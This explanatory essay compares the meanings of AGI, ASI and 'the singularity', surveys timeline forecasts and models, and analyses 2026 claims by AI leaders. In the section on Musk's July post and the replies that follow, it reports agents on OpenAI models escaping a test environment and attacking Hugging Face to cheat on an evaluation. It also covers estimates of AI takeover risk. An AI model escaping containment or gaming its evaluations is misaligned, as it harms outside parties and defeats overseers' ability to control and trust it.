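Restraint would separate the two milestones only if it limited what happens after someone builds an ASI. People might restrict the number of copies, ban further self-improvement or allow the system to work only on medical research. Most of the economy would then carry on without it. A pause that begins before anyone builds an ASI delays both the ASI and whatever it would have caused.

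In 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that restraint would last. If one country's economy grows by 3% a year and an equally large rival uses ASI to grow by 30%, the rival's economy is about ten times as large after a decade. Genewein and colleagues note that states that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand at the expense of states that refuse them. They consider effective global coordination hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) also point out in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that more than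 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but the industry carried on.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions on AI to erode. They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and they think rival states can match the best systems within months. This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. It is a weaker argument against limiting large-scale use, because an economy can't double every few months without many new factories, mines and power stations, which inspectors could see.

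Public opinion might also limit the development or use of ASI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large accident, or a convincing near miss, could make further steps towards ASI politically impossible even if they remained technically feasible. If the accident came after the first ASI, the same reaction might lead to strict limits on its use. How long those limits lasted would depend on whether the countries that accepted them believed others were doing the same.

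### An unpredictable mind in a slow economy

All these obstacles work against the singularity as runaway growth, but they do much less to prevent Vinge's event horizon, beyond which prediction fails. For example, a government could allow a single ASI to advise it and ban every other use. Output might still grow by 2% a year, as before, but the ASI may propose a treaty, a tax or a theory of physics that no human would have thought of, for reasons that no human can fully follow. Economists could still forecast next year's growth fairly well, while historians and diplomats could no longer tell where events were heading.

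If AI ability levelled off far above human level, the plateau wouldn't make it much easier to predict what an ASI could do. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can say today which problems an ASI could solve, because forecasts based on current systems quickly become uncertain and theory rules out very little of practical interest.

Slow adoption also does less to prevent sudden harm than to prevent sudden growth. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their routines. Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks, since someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one of them. An AI that had barely affected national output could still help a criminal disable the financial system.

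A slow economy does give people time to study each proposal before they act on it, which makes surprises easier to manage. But the event horizon also depends on how people use the ASI. Genewein and colleagues point out that we might not recognise an ASI if we gave it only mundane tasks, and an ASI used only to sort post would make the future no harder to predict. Avoiding the event horizon would therefore mean limiting which decisions people hand over to the ASI, and a government could keep growth at 2% for decades without setting those limits.

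## What do forecasts say about the order and spacing of the milestones?

Many researchers have put dates or probabilities on these milestones, but they often forecast different events, all of which news reports may call "AGI". One estimates when machines will match a typical worker, another when they will outperform everyone at everything, and a third when an AI company could operate without its human researchers.

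### Human-level machines and what follows

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about the two milestones separately. They ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, long before today's language models, so its predicted dates are now mainly of historical interest. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

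They then asked people to assume that HLMI exists and to estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
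| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

People at the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall 75%, since they supplied 42% of the replies and were already committed to general AI as a research goal. The most-cited authors gave a median probability of only 50% that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

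It is tempting to add 30 years to 2040 and conclude that respondents saw a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070. But HLMI had only an even chance of existing by 2040, and half of 75% is 37.5%. The chance that HLMI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows before 2070 would raise that figure, but the survey doesn't show by how much. (Even this calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's beliefs.)

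The survey also can't show whether human-level AI has to come first. Respondents to the second question had to assume that HLMI already existed, so they couldn't answer that superintelligence would arrive before it or on the same day.

### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts later surveyed AI researchers on a much larger scale and also used the name HLMI, but for a far more demanding milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) quotes the two milestones from the 2023 survey as "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task", with a median date of 2047, and "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", with a median of 2116.

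The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every possible task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That could account for a long delay, but "automatable" normally describes what machines could do, whether or not employers have bought them. Much of the gap may therefore come from the wording.

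Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts also changed between the previous survey and the one a year later. The median for every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. The direction of these changes is probably more informative than any of the four dates.

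The demanding version of HLMI can also reverse the usual order. Taken literally, "every possible task" includes plumbing and surgery, whereas ASI is defined only by cognitive tasks. If robots capable of such physical work took longer to develop than superhuman cognitive ability, ASI would arrive before this kind of "human-level" AI.

A single group of people can give quite different dates for different tests, and any of those dates could be reported as a forecast of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier poll at a 2009 AGI conference, whose 21 participants gave AI an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040, and doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

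### Markets and models

Forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have usually given earlier dates than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the central estimates from these platforms and models fell in the 2030s. By 2025, predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus for both "weak" and "strong" AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five. The AI Futures Project cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

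The models also forecast different milestones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and from that got a median date of 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Because this milestone is defined by its effect on the world, slow adoption could delay it even if the technology were ready. A later model by Davidson originally gave 2040 for AGI, but it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth of computing power and better algorithms.

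Some older forecasts look surprisingly good. Since 2001, Shane Legg has given human-level AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Another way to forecast AGI is to extrapolate revenue. The AI Futures Project assumed that the leading AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, would keep growing 4.1-fold every year. It would then reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, a figure on the scale of the world economy. The project gives this method some weight but admits that it is somewhat silly, because fast-growing technology industries have always levelled off. It is also unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

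### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion. It has largely replaced the term "AGI" in its models with five narrower milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Can do all of a leading AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete |
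| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

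Suppose the median lawyer scores 100 on a test of legal skill and the best lawyer scores 150. A system that scored 150 would meet the TED-AI standard in law, but an ASI would need to score 250 and have a similar lead in virtually every other cognitive field.

Part of this order follows from the definitions. An ASI also meets the standard for TED-AI, and a system that automates all AI research also automates the coding. But the order of SIAR and TED-AI is a prediction about how the technology will develop, because a system could become far better than any human at AI research before it matched the best lawyers, or it could match the best experts in every field before it became that good at AI research.

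To predict the AC, the December 2025 model starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, staff and AI help with research. To get from an AC to a SAR, AI also needs *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. After that, the model estimates how quickly AI improves itself.

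The speed of that last stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. It doesn't under the median settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters. With those settings, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings get shorter. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity", which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by an intelligence explosion. AI can still reach ASI without it, because companies also keep adding chips.

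### How long between the milestones?

In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports the December 2025 model's representative dates as May 2031 for an AC and July 2034 for ASI, 38 months apart. The headline gives 2031 as a possible date for *AGI*, but an AC only has to automate coding and could still be poor at law or medicine.

Lifland expected a somewhat shorter gap than the model predicted. With his settings, the model gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow an AC within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and its effects on the rest of the economy. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median chance of only 10% that ASI would arrive within two years of a machine that could already do most professions.

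If the first milestone comes early, the last might also follow it sooner. In the model, early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because some of the same assumptions speed up both. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, isn't sure this is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

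The project considers its estimates of these gaps rough. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates, and the step from skill at AI research to general ability is one of the model's crudest parts. The model is therefore weakest on the link between AGI and ASI, which makes it less useful for judging whether one leads to the other.

### The revision of November 2026

The project's dates have moved both earlier and later. The scenario published in April 2025 had both automated coding and superintelligence arriving in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the project later moved its date for superintelligence to 2034. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. A scenario follows one plausible path, so its date need not match anyone's median forecast.

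METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's previous median for a SAR had been about 2030, according to Zvi.

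The team was reacting partly to the failure of its own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November at less than 4%. The team derives that factor from METR's estimates.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of predicting a SAR:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027.
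- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the older model that match METR's current estimate gives a median of February 2027.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks because all four methods rely on evidence from one company, and the first and last also rely on METR's estimate of the acceleration. If that estimate is too high, both dates are probably too early.

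In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the same evidence makes a strong case that full automation of AI research is closer than he had expected, but only a moderate case that an intelligence explosion will follow it. Only the second conclusion changes the expected time between the two milestones.

### Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave several forecasts in November. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives a lower figure because a takeover requires AI to actually overpower governments, while the one-in-three figure requires only that it could.

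If the two figures cover the same period, and only a superintelligence of this kind could take over, they imply that such a superintelligence, if it existed, would have about a 30% chance of taking over within that period. Someone who read only the headlines might think that Christiano had suddenly lowered his estimate from one in three to one in ten.

In the interview, as quoted by Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says there is a "reasonable chance" that within a year AI systems will be much better than humans at almost everything, which is close to the usual definition of ASI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said in a lecture that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at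 everything and think far faster.

Christiano is known for predicting a slow takeoff. These forecasts don't necessarily contradict that, because how soon superintelligence arrives depends on how far the takeoff has already progressed as well as on its speed.

### Slower forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the step from a SAR to TED-AI. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or business that it can't collect inside a laboratory. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they aren't evidence that this step will be easy. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely. The objection is still strong, because the model is so rough at this step.

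Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up research as much as METR thinks. His calculations imply that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to keep OpenAI's best models, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared those models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The 1.3 figure therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, so the total speed-up from AI is probably higher.

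In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with what AI does at work. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is much messier. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google, while the AI Futures Project's revision relies mostly on data from Anthropic, so both could be accurate about the companies they describe.

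In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that even the lower probability warranted serious preparation.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The 13-year gap partly reflects a real disagreement, but full automation and superintelligence are different events, and a median of 2040 is compatible with a one-in-five chance of something dramatic before 2029.

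Zvi is between the two camps. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

These writers also disagree about which milestone to call "superintelligence". Zvi uses the term for both a SAR and TED-AI, Tadepalli uses it for TED-AI, and the AI Futures Project reserves it for the last milestone on its list. Under a strict definition of AGI, what Tadepalli calls superintelligence counts only as AGI.

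### One future with three dates for AGI

Imagine three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Carla, who agree about everything that will happen.

| Year | What all three expect |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI outperforms the median person at most cognitive tasks |
| 2031 | AI can do all AI research without human help |
| 2033 | AI matches the best experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| 2034 | AI far exceeds every human at virtually every cognitive task |
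| 2041 | Machines can do every human job, including physical ones |

Ana uses the median-human standard, so she predicts AGI in 2028 and ASI six years later, in 2034. Ben requires AGI to match the best experts, and he predicts it in 2033 and ASI a year later, also in 2034. Ana seems to expect an earlier AGI and a slower takeoff than Ben does.

Carla says a machine isn't an AGI until it can do every job. She dates AGI to 2041, seven years after ASI. The three could agree on every event in the table and still argue about whether AGI must come first.

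People can also mistake a shared date for agreement. Two people who both say "AGI by 2028" may expect very different futures if one means a system that beats the median person at most tasks and the other means TED-AI.

### How to restate "AGI by 2028"

A version that other people could check might read as follows:

*There is a 40% chance that, before 1 January 2029, some company will have an AI system, released or not, that works without human help and matches the best human experts on at least 95% of a published list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development.*

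The threshold is the most important detail in a forecast, but others matter too. "By 2028" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, which is a big difference when forecasters expect major changes within months. Whether the system has to be released also matters, because companies use models internally before they sell them. Without a probability, readers can't tell whether 2028 is the forecaster's median, the most likely single year or just a date that seems possible.

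The condition at the end also changes the number. If the forecaster sees a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would prevent such a system from arriving in time, the unconditional forecast is 70% of 40%, or 28%. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assumed no slowdown in their November forecasts while calling for a slowdown, so they were not simply predicting what would happen.

To estimate the gap to ASI, forecasters need a separate question, such as "If this system exists, how likely is it that another will far exceed every human on the same tasks within two years?" To test the order, they also need to ask whether the same system will be the first to reach both the lower and the higher standard.

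"The singularity" is harder to restate as a forecasting question, because a forecaster first has to choose one of its meanings. Müller and Bostrom left the word out of their questionnaire, along with "artificial general intelligence", because they thought such terms would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. If the singularity means very rapid economic growth, one could ask how likely world output is to double within a single year before 2050. Someone who expects ASI next year but slow economic growth could answer "very unlikely".

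## Why are the three terms so often confused?

On 25 July 2026, the podcast *Relentless* published an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Within two days, American news sites were explaining the word in different ways. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, while *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) described it as the point at which the technology can improve itself. The first definition is close to that of ASI, but the second describes recursive self-improvement, which could begin years before ASI and perhaps before AGI.

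### A belief in fast takeoff

If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, those two definitions give nearly the same date, and confusing them does little harm. If it lasts ten years, AI might begin to improve itself in 2027 and surpass humans in 2037. Readers of the two articles would then understand the same remark very differently.

Some explanations assume a fast takeoff without saying so. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* first calls AGI the singularity's "primary catalyst", because an AGI could improve itself, trigger ASI and quickly exceed its creators' intelligence. It later treats the claim that the singularity is here as a claim that we have passed "the point of no return on the path to AGI". The singularity therefore follows AGI in the first passage and precedes it in the second. A reader who expects all the milestones within a few weeks might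 not notice that the order has changed.

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* distinguishes AGI from the singularity quite clearly, but then presents four "declarations" about the singularity, one of which is about AGI. In March 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. Huang seems to keep the two ideas separate, since The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Someone can consistently believe that AGI has arrived without a singularity.

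### Thresholds that move

Kurzweil chose passing a valid Turing test as his sign of human-level intelligence. Researchers have claimed for years that AI can pass such a test, but few people now treat passing as proof of AGI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and that the benchmark moves because what convinces people changes.

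Moving a threshold can be reasonable. If pupils can pass an exam by memorising last year's answers, the school should change the exam. But the thresholds for AGI have mostly moved upwards, which brings the definition of AGI closer to that of ASI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an especially high bar for AGI. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, his "Einstein test" would check whether a model limited to what people knew in 1901 could make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity. A machine that passed would have outdone almost every physicist who ever lived. Yet Genewein and colleagues, researchers at the same company, put AGI at the level of the median human.

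Because "AGI" covers so much, people need another word for anything more advanced. Marketing AI Institute says AI leaders no longer talk only about AGI and are explicitly planning for superintelligence. That could mean they have become more ambitious, or that the term "AGI" no longer impresses people.

### Sudden words for gradual change

"Singularity", "event horizon" and "takeoff" all suggest a single moment, but AI abilities improve unevenly over years. When people use these words to describe that process, they naturally ask which day it happened, and each can pick a different day.

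Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes AI progress both as a threshold already crossed and as a gradual process. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Later he writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

Seth told Live Science almost the same thing about exponential curves, but he meant it as a warning. The steepness of the curve ahead, like Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", is not evidence that we have reached a special point. Seth thinks we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

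### Contracts and company names

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to include an "AGI clause", which made some of the companies' rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Both companies therefore had financial reasons to care how AGI was defined.

The current version replaces that line with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that the clause is gone. The companies agreed on new terms without agreeing on what AGI is. Under these terms, the AGI claims OpenAI's president made in September could no longer change what OpenAI owed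 Microsoft, so the old clause doesn't explain them.

The names of AI labs add to the confusion. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta created in 2025, are both named after something they hope to build. Altman also calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". These labels aren't dishonest, but a reader who doesn't know that superintelligence has yet to be built might well think that a new model from a superintelligence laboratory is one.

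### Three declarations in 2026

Hassabis ended Google's annual I/O presentation on 19 May by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he explains that he wanted to be authentic about his thinking on AGI, and that he interprets the singularity as "the era that we're in".

The explanation doesn't quite fit the metaphor. Foothills come before the mountain, so the metaphor puts the singularity ahead of us, but the explanation describes an era we are already in. Hassabis's other remarks support the reading that the singularity is still ahead. La Gaceta reports that he put full AGI only a few years away, expected it to arrive gradually rather than on a single day, and thought it impossible to predict with certainty what would follow. His use of "singularity" is closest to von Neumann's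 break in human affairs, combined with Vinge's prediction horizon. His remark implies that AGI is near, but not that AGI or ASI already exists.

On 22 July, Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity," in reply to a post about recent advances. One of these was an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Live Science says Musk also pointed to mathematical problems that AI had solved.

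Musk didn't define the word. The *accelerating change* sense fits best, because his evidence is a series of surprising advances in a short time. In that sense, the claim implies neither AGI nor ASI, since a system can be excellent at mathematics and computer security but poor at much else. In Vinge's sense, Musk would be claiming that superhuman intelligence already exists, and these advances are much too narrow to show that.

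Altman's remark is harder to classify. He added that "this is the moment" he and his colleagues used to discuss, not very seriously, at lunch. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, those conversations were about superintelligent AI, and Altman said he had started thinking about "the next thing", which makes it sound as if ASI has practically arrived. But if ABC News is right that he meant self-improvement, the remark doesn't imply ASI or even AGI.

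### Altman's essay and his podcast remark

The 2025 essay makes the second reading more likely. In it, Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was *close* to building superintelligence, so in his usage a singularity can be under way before any ASI exists. He described the early stage as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which people use AI tools to build better AI. He explicitly distinguished this from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

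*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took Altman's "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Vinge's school uses the term for the point beyond which prediction fails, and Altman doesn't write as if he had passed that point. He predicts that AI will probably produce novel insights in 2026, that robots may do tasks in the real world in 2027, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. But he finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, so his horizon in Vinge's sense seems to be about ten years away, at least for science.

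In the essay, Altman attached conditions to the biggest changes he described. He wrote that progress would be quite different if AI could do ten years of research in one year or one month, or if the first million humanoid robots could run the whole supply chain needed to build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He left these conditions out of the podcast remark, although OpenAI hadn't met them. In September, its research agents still needed a good deal of human help.

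His emphasis also changed. In the essay, he spreads the singularity over decades and expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". On the podcast, he called the present "the moment". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease) reads the essay partly as persuasion, starting with its title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. The podcast remark sounds more dramatic, but both fit the idea that the singularity is a long process that has already begun.

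| Statement | Closest sense of "singularity" | Does it imply that AGI exists? | Does it imply that ASI exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, May | Break in human affairs, with a prediction horizon | No, but it should within a few years | No |
| Musk, July | Accelerating change | No | No |
| Altman, July | Early recursive self-improvement | No | No, unless he meant what he used to discuss at lunch |

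### The replies

Shivam reports that several researchers replied to Altman in comments to Business Insider. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the claim himself. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That forecast is a strong objection to his claim if the singularity is a research loop that runs without people.

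"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. He is right if "singularity" means Good's intelligence explosion, but if it means accelerating change, rapid enough progress is the singularity. Evidence of accelerating change can be weak, though. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next frontier model and 73 to reach the one after that, but as Shivam notes, more frequent releases don't prove that abilities are growing faster, because version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

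Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, but notices no change. If the comparison is fair, Altman might be right, but he couldn't tell just by looking around. Bostrom also gave a reason to doubt Altman, saying he sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because current systems can't keep learning from experience. Quoted in The Week, he compared them to a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

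In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus tested the claim that we have reached the Singularity against several definitions. He argued that people can still switch AI off, haven't merged with it through brain implants and can still see some way into the future. To test Good's definition, he used the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do at most two of them. He also pointed out that some companies were hiring people again after boasting that AI had let them cut jobs.

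These are good objections to the stronger senses of "singularity", but Marcus went too far in concluding that we aren't there "no matter how you slice it", because he didn't test the weakest senses, such as self-improving technology. People had been using AI to build better AI for some time, and METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the singularity, though Hassabis had at least tried. Marcus does call "foothills" the safer word.

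The author James Barrat, who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman. He said the Hugging Face breach showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group also associates the singularity with a loss of control, but he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI agents were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

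Jackson's account fits the incident better, but the breach probably isn't evidence about a singularity at all. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames a badly built test environment. A fairly weak system might escape from one like that, because the quality of the environment may matter more than the system's intelligence. Loss of control is a serious problem, but it isn't one of the nine meanings in Sandberg's catalogue, and it can happen without runaway growth or superhuman intelligence.

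### The mathematical results of November

The debate started again in late November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says we are "not yet in a post-human Singularity" but "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It is hard to tell which threshold this means.

The most impressive evidence is a reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to VentureBeat, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step mechanically. The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof.

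The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open, and traditional peer review was far behind the machine checks. One report can therefore call the hypothesis proved while another calls it open, depending on which kind of acceptance each uses as its standard. VentureBeat's article relies partly on other outlets and Wikipedia, so the certification and the code would be better evidence.

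Some of the other results are less secure. A physicist at Stanford and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to develop a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which remains unverified and disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had done this.

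Even if all of these results are correct, including the theory of gravity, they would show extraordinary ability in mathematics and theoretical physics, not that a system could run a hospital or even a small shop. So they don't establish AGI, let alone ASI. People still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. The sense of "singularity" that fits best is accelerating change in a few sciences.

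The word "singularity" is used even more loosely as a heading for any large question about AI. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a November package called "Welcome to the Singularity", collected six people's views on whether AI can be morally good, whether humans should merge with it and whether it will become conscious. Merging with machines is at least part of Kurzweil's singularity. Consciousness is a separate matter, because an AI might not need it to transform the economy and might have it without doing so.

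### "Super intelligence" by presidential order

President Trump's renaming goes further by changing the name of the whole technology. He told the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and a week later he signed the order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead. The White House's reason, quoted in Schwartz's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (2026), is that the technology's abilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the old term. That may well be true, but a machine can exceed what people expected decades ago without being more capable than people.

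In October Trump extended his campaign beyond the government. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that he called the new name "highly accepted" and anyone unwilling to use it "THE ENEMY!" Later that month, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart, he asked when The Wall Street Journal would adopt the name. He also announced that "artificial intelligence" would soon be officially banned in all relevant documents and everywhere else.

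At that point, the wider ban was only a promise. The September order doesn't bind newspapers or companies, and Fortune and VentureBeat were both still writing "AI" in late November.

The new name, "super intelligence", covers all AI, including spam filters. Renaming these systems doesn't make them more capable, but it means we need another term for what "superintelligence" originally meant.

The same thing happens to statements about AI. "America has superintelligence" becomes true without anyone building anything new, and a forecast of superintelligence by 2034 seems to be about something that already exists. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence seems to want to ban all AI, including spam filters. Switching to "ASI" would avoid the problem, but the A stands for "artificial", the word Trump wants to get rid of.

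### Is loose usage defensible?

The best defence of people like Altman and Hassabis is that a gradual transition has no sharp boundary. Nobody can say on which day a child became a capable adult, and the legal age of adulthood is only a convention. It would be unfair to demand an exact date for the singularity from someone who thinks it will unfold over 20 years.

But this defends only *vagueness*, which means that a word has blurred edges. "Singularity" is also *ambiguous*, like "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. The lack of a sharp line between slow and fast progress is no reason to use one word for fast progress, superhuman minds and a loss of control.

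Loose usage also makes claims hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat every new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. It is then unclear what would count as evidence against the claim.

Some critics think the vagueness is deliberate. Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies talk "nonsense just to keep the hype afloat", and he called the mixing of AGI with the singularity a "deliberate confusion". The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the related argument that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic for promoting commercial AI products.

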